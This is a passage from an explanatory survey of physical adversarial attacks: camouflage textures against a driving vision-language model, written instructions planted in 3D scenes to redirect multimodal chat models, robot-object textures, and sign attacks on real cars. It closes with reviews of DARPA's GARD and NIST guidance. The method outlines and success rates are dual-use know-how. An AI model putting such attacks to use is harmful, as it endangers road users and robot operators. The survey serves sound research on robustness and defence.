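In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) painted a whole simulated car to attack Dolphins, a model that answers questions about what is in a traffic scene, what will happen next and what the driver should do. Their program searched for a texture that moved the model's internal representation of the image as far as possible from its representation of the unpainted car, rather than one that made a particular sentence more probable. The model's answers all depend on its representation of the image, so one texture can spoil answers to many different questions.

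The attack succeeded on 78% of questions about planning, 56% about prediction and 28% about perception, for an average of 54%. The best earlier camouflage method averaged 24%. A random texture never succeeded, but it changed the wording of the answers. When a language model graded the answers against the originals, those for the random texture scored 8.2 out of 10 and those for the computed texture scored 4.3.

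Kong and colleagues found that the attack still often failed at a camera angle of 22.5 degrees, so they sampled that angle three times as often as the others. It also worked less well at 10 metres than at 5, so they added enlarged and cropped views. Their reported rates come from simulated scenes.

An attacker may not need a computed texture if the model can process written text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, put objects bearing written instructions into 3D scenes viewed by multimodal chat models, which accept pictures as well as text. They fixed the text and searched for a plausible position and orientation at which the model would follow it, whereas the turtle's makers could choose only the colours. They report success against several models as the camera moved through the scene. A person could also read the instructions, so the attack lacks the turtle's main advantage,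 that people saw only a turtle.

### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as an order to put a bowl on a plate, and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, computed textures for the objects that such robots handle. With x the original texture and x′ the altered one, their basic attack is:

maximise Σ_t w_t · (1/M) · Σ_m ‖ π(O_{t,m}(x′), l) − π(O_{t,m}(x), l) ‖

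O_{t,m} is the picture at moment t from viewpoint m, l is the instruction, and π is the movement the model outputs. The attacker wants this movement to differ from the one the model would output with the ordinary object. The sum over m averages over viewpoints, as the turtle attack did. The sum over t is new, and it is included because a robot needs hundreds of pictures to complete a task and one bad movement may not ruin the task.

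The weights w_t are larger when the picture is changing quickly, such as when the gripper closes on the object. One model failed 88.1% of its tasks with these weights and 82.1% with equal weights. The robot simulator could not compute gradients for an object's colours, so the team drew the object in a second renderer that could, and pasted it into the simulator's picture. They added EOT to prepare the attack for real cameras and lighting.

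They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that range from placing an object correctly to carrying out several steps in a row. The robot attempted each task 50 times. The table gives average failure rates.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Random noise on the texture | Texture meant to disrupt | Texture meant to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
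| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The noise column shows that an unfamiliar appearance explains little of the increase. Painting the objects plain red, green, blue or yellow also did little harm. In the test reported in the last column, the attacker wanted the gripper to go to a different place, but the figures count every failed task, whether or not the gripper went there. Chen and colleagues do report that the models' movements came close to the ones the attacker wanted.

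The textures also worked on models that the team had not used to make them, especially closely related ones. Textures made for OpenVLA caused failure rates of 62% to 71% in OpenVLA-OFT, but only 28% to 37% in π0.5, which comes from a different model family.

The team ran each physical task 100 times, using a Franka Panda arm with one camera and 3D-printed objects. Altering the objects' texture did more damage than adding a printed flat patch. The robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of runs with the altered objects, 41% to 51% with patches, and 50% to 57% with patches computed with EOT. Working out how much of the 67% came from the texture would require the failure rate with ordinary printed objects. In simulation, the robot failed 3% to 24% of the time with ordinary objects, but a real arm may fail more often.

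### The results side by side

The rates below measure different things, so a higher number does not always mean a stronger attack. "Known" means the attacker used the model's internals to make the object.

| Study | Object | Model | Access | Printed or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Grey shoe | Inception v3 | Known | Simulated | Any wrong label in 100% of views |
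| Yao and colleagues | Grey shoe | 11 other classifiers | Not used | Simulated | Any wrong label in 93–100% |
| Zeybey and colleagues | 8 objects | CLIP | Known | Simulated | Accuracy from new positions fell from 91% to 35% |
| Huang and colleagues | 20 objects | ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121 | Known | Printed | Chosen label in 76–92% of frames |
| Huang and colleagues | The same 20 | 10 other classifiers per set | Not used | Printed | Chosen label in 21–90% |
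| Huang and colleagues | 100 objects | BLIP | Not used | Simulated | Chosen label in 32% of captions |
| Cao and colleagues | Cube | Apollo LiDAR | Known | Printed, full size | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Cao and colleagues | Traffic cone | Apollo camera and LiDAR | Known | Printed, miniature | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
| Kong and colleagues | Car | Dolphins | Known | Simulated | 54% success, against 0% for random paint |
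| Chen and colleagues | Objects for robot tasks | Four robot models | Known | Simulated | Average failures rose from 3–24% to 69–88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Objects for robot tasks | Real robot arm | – | Printed | 67% of runs failed |

Only Huang's group both printed objects and measured how often classifiers that weren't used to design them gave a label chosen in advance. This is the closest test of how classifiers might label the turtle outside the laboratory.

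No study up to December 2026 seems to report how a newer classifier or a multimodal chat model labels the original turtle, its photographs or its texture. Huang and colleagues list the turtle's method as lacking transfer in a comparison with their own, but they give no measurement. That leaves only Athalye's remark to Fortune that other software had made errors too. The turtle's program adjusted each texture point separately, much like the method that almost never produced a chosen label on a second network. A newer classifier might therefore misclassify the turtle from some angles without calling it a rifle, but that is a guess based on other objects.

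## 2018 to 2026: whether such objects threaten deployed vision systems

Athalye and colleagues used the turtle to show that a moving camera does not by itself protect a vision system from adversarial examples. They also made the broader claim that adversarial objects are a practical concern for real-world systems.

That step assumes at least four more things. One is that the attacker knows the model's internals or can make an object that also fools other models. Companies that sell cars or security scanners seldom publish their networks. Secrecy protects them only partly, because classifiers that had not been used to design the objects printed in Beijing in 2023 often still gave them the label the attackers had chosen. Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it. According to MIT CSAIL, the turtle's makers presented attacks of this kind in 2018 that made classifiers mistake cats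 for guacamole, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry later made black-box attacks several times faster. But these attacks need the system's output for a long series of altered images, and a bystander does not see the output of a passing car's system.

The object also has to dominate the picture, as the turtle did in its simulated views. Cameras in cars and public places record crowded scenes, so their software usually has to detect objects first. By 2018 attackers had also defeated object detectors, though with flat signs and conspicuous patterns.

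Athalye and colleagues' conclusion also assumes a system with one camera that processes each image separately. Adding a LiDAR or combining many frames makes the attack harder, although a miniature traffic cone went undetected by both a camera and a LiDAR.

Finally, an attacker has to gain from the error, and it is hard to see who would gain from having a turtle classified as a rifle. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm can carry a toy gun. A rifle that a scanner classifies as a turtle would be much more useful to a criminal, but the students' ten simulated shapes did not include a weapon.

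### Cheaper ways to fool a machine

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the question of gain their main objection to much of the field. They were not outsiders. Justin Gilmer had helped write the adversarial patch paper, and Ian Goodfellow was another of the five authors. They mainly criticised papers on defences, most of which assume that an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack under those rules and could not find one. They sorted more plausible attackers by what each is free to submit:

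| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | Passing face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
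| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Spammers, malware writers and video pirates were already evading automatic filters in 2018. Pirates used crude methods, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers did not mind. The turtle counts as a change to a given input that preserves its content, since its makers required only that people could still recognise it. It is therefore less open to the criticism of invisible changes than to the question of why anyone would make such an object.

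For the stop sign, the usual motivating example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants cars to crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, from every angle and in any light. Someone who wants the car to read a different sign can cover the original with a picture of the new one. Signs also blow over in storms or go missing, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers have to make cars that cope with missing and misleading signs anyway.

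They add that an attacker can often succeed with a "test set attack", which means submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who needs just one mistake would not need many tries. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Gilmer's group also tested crude changes against Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, then the best available, which nobody had broken under the attack conditions it was designed for. Changing only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model.

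The objection is weaker where an attacker wants to go unnoticed. Drivers can see a sign lying on the ground, and somebody will report it. People keep stopping at an altered sign that looks normal and have no reason to replace it. Gilmer's group accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but regard this as an advantage rather than a requirement.

### The case for testing the worst case

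Ilyas answered a similar doubt when he talked to MIT CSAIL. He said that even people who do not expect anyone to tamper with their stop sign should find it "troubling that it's a possibility". On this view, the turtle is a way of finding faults, regardless of who might exploit them. Tests on ordinary photographs would almost certainly never include a turtle with those particular colours, so only a deliberate search was likely to find the error.

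Gilmer and colleagues accept that such faults are real, and write at the end of their paper that errors found by an optimising adversary "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". They prefer that researchers present most of this work as a contribution to machine learning, and claim a security benefit only when they can describe a realistic attacker.

Goodfellow's co-authors suspected that a classifier with more errors must be easier to attack. He disagreed, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought that for security, the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them on many models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, searches a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, yet it finds an error on most undefended models. The turtle's error is serious by one of his criteria, since it is highly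 repeatable. But it was easy to find only with the model's gradients, and nobody has measured how well it transfers to other models.

He also suggested choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker is present. Suppose attacks make up a share q of all inputs, and a model is right with probability A on ordinary inputs and R on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is:

(1 − q) · A + q · R

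If a defence costs a points of ordinary accuracy and gains r points under attack, it is worth having when:

q > a / (a + r)

A defence that lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 45 points on attacked ones would improve overall accuracy only if more than one input in ten were an attack. In the example that the paper reproduces from earlier work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, the threshold was 7.1%. It seems very unlikely that anyone would tamper with 7% of road signs. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight, and missing a stop sign at a busy junction is far more serious than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

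### Whether a car runs the stop sign

A car contains much more than a detector. Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller works the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether earlier attacks on stop signs would make such a car break the law. The researchers, mostly from the University of California, Irvine, combined real pictures with a simulated drive:

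1. They printed full-size altered signs, stood them beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, as a car in the lane would see them.
2. They ran detectors on the videos and measured how often each one found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range.
3. In a driving simulator, they passed the sign's true position to the car or withheld it at random, frame by frame, at the measured rates.
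4. They ran a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and standard controllers, and counted how often the car crossed the stop line.

They drove ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table uses the researchers' abbreviations for the attacks. RP2 is the two-sticker attack that Eykholt and colleagues published in July 2018, and SIB and FTE are attacks from 2019 and 2022.

| Detector | Attack | Success against the detector | Runs past the stop line |
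|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The car never ran the stop sign, mainly because most of the attacks worked at the wrong distances from it. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. When the sign was 15 to 20 metres away, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB version in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it while the car still had room to brake.

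The success rates against the detectors are also less impressive than they look. The 71.2% for YOLO v2 equals its average miss rate over the nine distance ranges. By the same calculation, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, because it detected neither sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers had a clear effect only in the last 10 metres, which is too late to matter at 30 mph.

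The simulation may understate the threat because it withheld detections independently in each frame. Real misses probably come in runs, since neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same position, and a tracker handles long gaps much worse than scattered misses.

Wang and colleagues then designed a better attack, SysAdv. They found that earlier attackers had optimised their attacks on an unrealistic mix of sign sizes and had ignored the distance a car needs to brake. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. If an attacker samples widths evenly between those at 45 metres and at 4 metres, only about a fifth of the views show the sign from more than 15 metres away, although the car covers almost three-quarters of its approach there. Correcting this means choosing a better distribution of views, a choice the turtle's makers also faced when they set the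 ranges for EOT. SysAdv raised the rate of violations from zero to around 70%.

As in July 2017, an attack designed for the harder test did much better than existing ones. But the car was still simulated, and its software was assembled from published parts.

### Four cars on a car park roof

Other teams tested real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs and no access to the car's software. In March 2022, the University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* described another successful attack, which worked by day and night and at up to 30 metres. That result came from one 2021 model, so it is limited evidence about other cars.

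In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, the Irvine group tested the sign-recognition systems of four cars. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, but listed five candidates: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test.

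They used the same three attacks to try to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Since they could not inspect the cars' software, they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on it transferring to the cars. They tested each combination three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it.

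| Car | Remembered a sign for a minute | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Does not display it |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | Does not display it | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Does not display it | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, which gives an overall rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar detectors. Their figures were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, and fooled C2 when computed on Faster R-CNN. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and fooled none of the four. FTE appears to be the attack in the University of Maryland's announcement, so its earlier success did not extend to these models. (The Irvine group had to rebuild all three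 attacks because nobody had released the code, although their version of FTE did as well as the original on the detector it was made for.)

Each combination was run only three times. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of tests, so a few of the 28 failures may involve attacks that sometimes work, though it is unlikely that many do.

The researchers think the cars' memory of signs explains part of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

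To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car see a sign that is not there, one success is enough. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chances are:

hiding a sign: pⁿ
faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and fakes one about 97% of the time. When the Irvine group recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

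This is a stronger defence than the majority vote the Illinois team proposed in 2017, because a few good frames can outweigh any number of bad ones. It also means the argument about moving cameras was partly right for hiding attacks but wrong for fake signs, because every extra frame makes a fake sign more likely to work.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. C1 had no memory but resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign display, while the only car that any attack fooled did have it. Unfamiliar software probably stopped most of the patterns before memory made any difference. The experiment also measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they would have driven through a junction.

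### Failures without an attacker

Researchers made all the altered signs in these tests. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted on failures that occurred without altered objects. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's driverless cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

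The order of 11 November covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Safety problems had now halted its freeway service twice that year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction would remain until the company corrected the problems.

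These incidents fit Gilmer and colleagues' argument that a car has to deal with plenty of strange situations even when no one is attacking it. Construction crews move cones, close lanes and cover signs on many roads every day. A company deciding what its engineers should work on next would have good reason to start with such situations.

The comparison is limited because a car can enter a closed lane either when it fails to detect the cones or when it detects them but doesn't treat the lane as closed, and only the first failure resembles the turtle. We also can't judge how bad a deliberate failure would be from how often ordinary ones occur. Road works appear where the road needs repair, whereas an attacker can choose the junction and the time of day, and use the same pattern in many places at once.

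### DARPA's GARD programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, took the threat seriously enough to start a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In its February announcement, DARPA (2019) gave what it called a commonly cited example, in which machine learning "used by a self-driving car" mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The details match Eykholt and colleagues' sign, which had fooled a separate classifier, not a car. DARPA also warned that a car attacked this way would accelerate through the stop sign, but the experiment had not tested this.

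DARPA was more careful in its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. It described physical attacks as little studied but "of prime importance to real systems", and planned at least one physical test in each of three phases. The plan covered several differences between the turtle experiment and an attack on a working system. Researchers had to consider detectors as well as classifiers, attackers who know nothing about the model, and, in the later phases, several sensors at once.

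DARPA set numerical goals using two ratios:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)
DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence. DFOM, the defence figure of merit, is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD compares that recovery with the existing defence's. For images, the DFOM goal rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and the DIBD goal rose from 1.3 to 3.

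DARPA's goals were ambitious when applied to CIFAR-10, a set of small images. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of them right, and a strong attack can reduce that to roughly zero. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' defence, which DARPA suggested as a possible baseline, keeps accuracy at 47%. A new defence would have to keep it at about 90% to reach a DFOM of 0.95, and at 141%, which is impossible, to reach a DIBD of 3. The DIBD goal can be met only where the older defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, as DARPA may have expected in its harder tests. For video and sound the final DIBD goal was 100, which could be met only if the older defence recovered almost nothing.

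DARPA also limited participants to published attacks, though the team running the tests could adapt them to each scenario. The rule was still risky because many randomised defences had failed only against attacks designed for them.

The programme's best-documented results are tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD and that the programme developed further
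- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool detectors in real scenes
- a Google collection of deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise

DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences. He gave no scores, so his statement does not show whether any of them came near the 2019 goals. He illustrated the danger with the example of a sticker that could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

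The turtle does not appear in the technical part of the call or in DARPA's summary of the programme. In the technical part, DARPA's example of a physical attack is stickers on a street sign. GARD's staff may well have known about the turtle, since the press had covered it widely, but nothing in these documents indicates that it prompted the programme or influenced its design.

### NIST's guide to attacks

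In the March 2025 edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, NIST cites the turtle paper as one of three references for the statement that some attacks are feasible in the physical world. It explains Sharif and colleagues' glasses, the stickers on road signs and ShapeShifter as examples, but does not describe the turtle or the baseball. NIST also cites Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's work on obfuscated gradients among the methods that improved on the first white-box attacks.

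The guide's account of attackers is relevant to the phrase "practical concern". NIST says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are studied mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary and to evaluate defenses. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. The turtle would therefore count as a worst-case test, much as Ilyas described it, and the six attacks on each car's display would count as the more realistic kind.

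NIST considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences. But the first two make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and formal verification takes a great deal of computation. NIST also wants evaluators to test any defence against strong attacks adapted to it. GARD's participants could not devise such attacks themselves.

NIST does not estimate how likely attacks with physical objects are. It deliberately leaves open how organisations should weigh such attacks when deciding whether to use a system, and suggests that those managing serious risks may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing.
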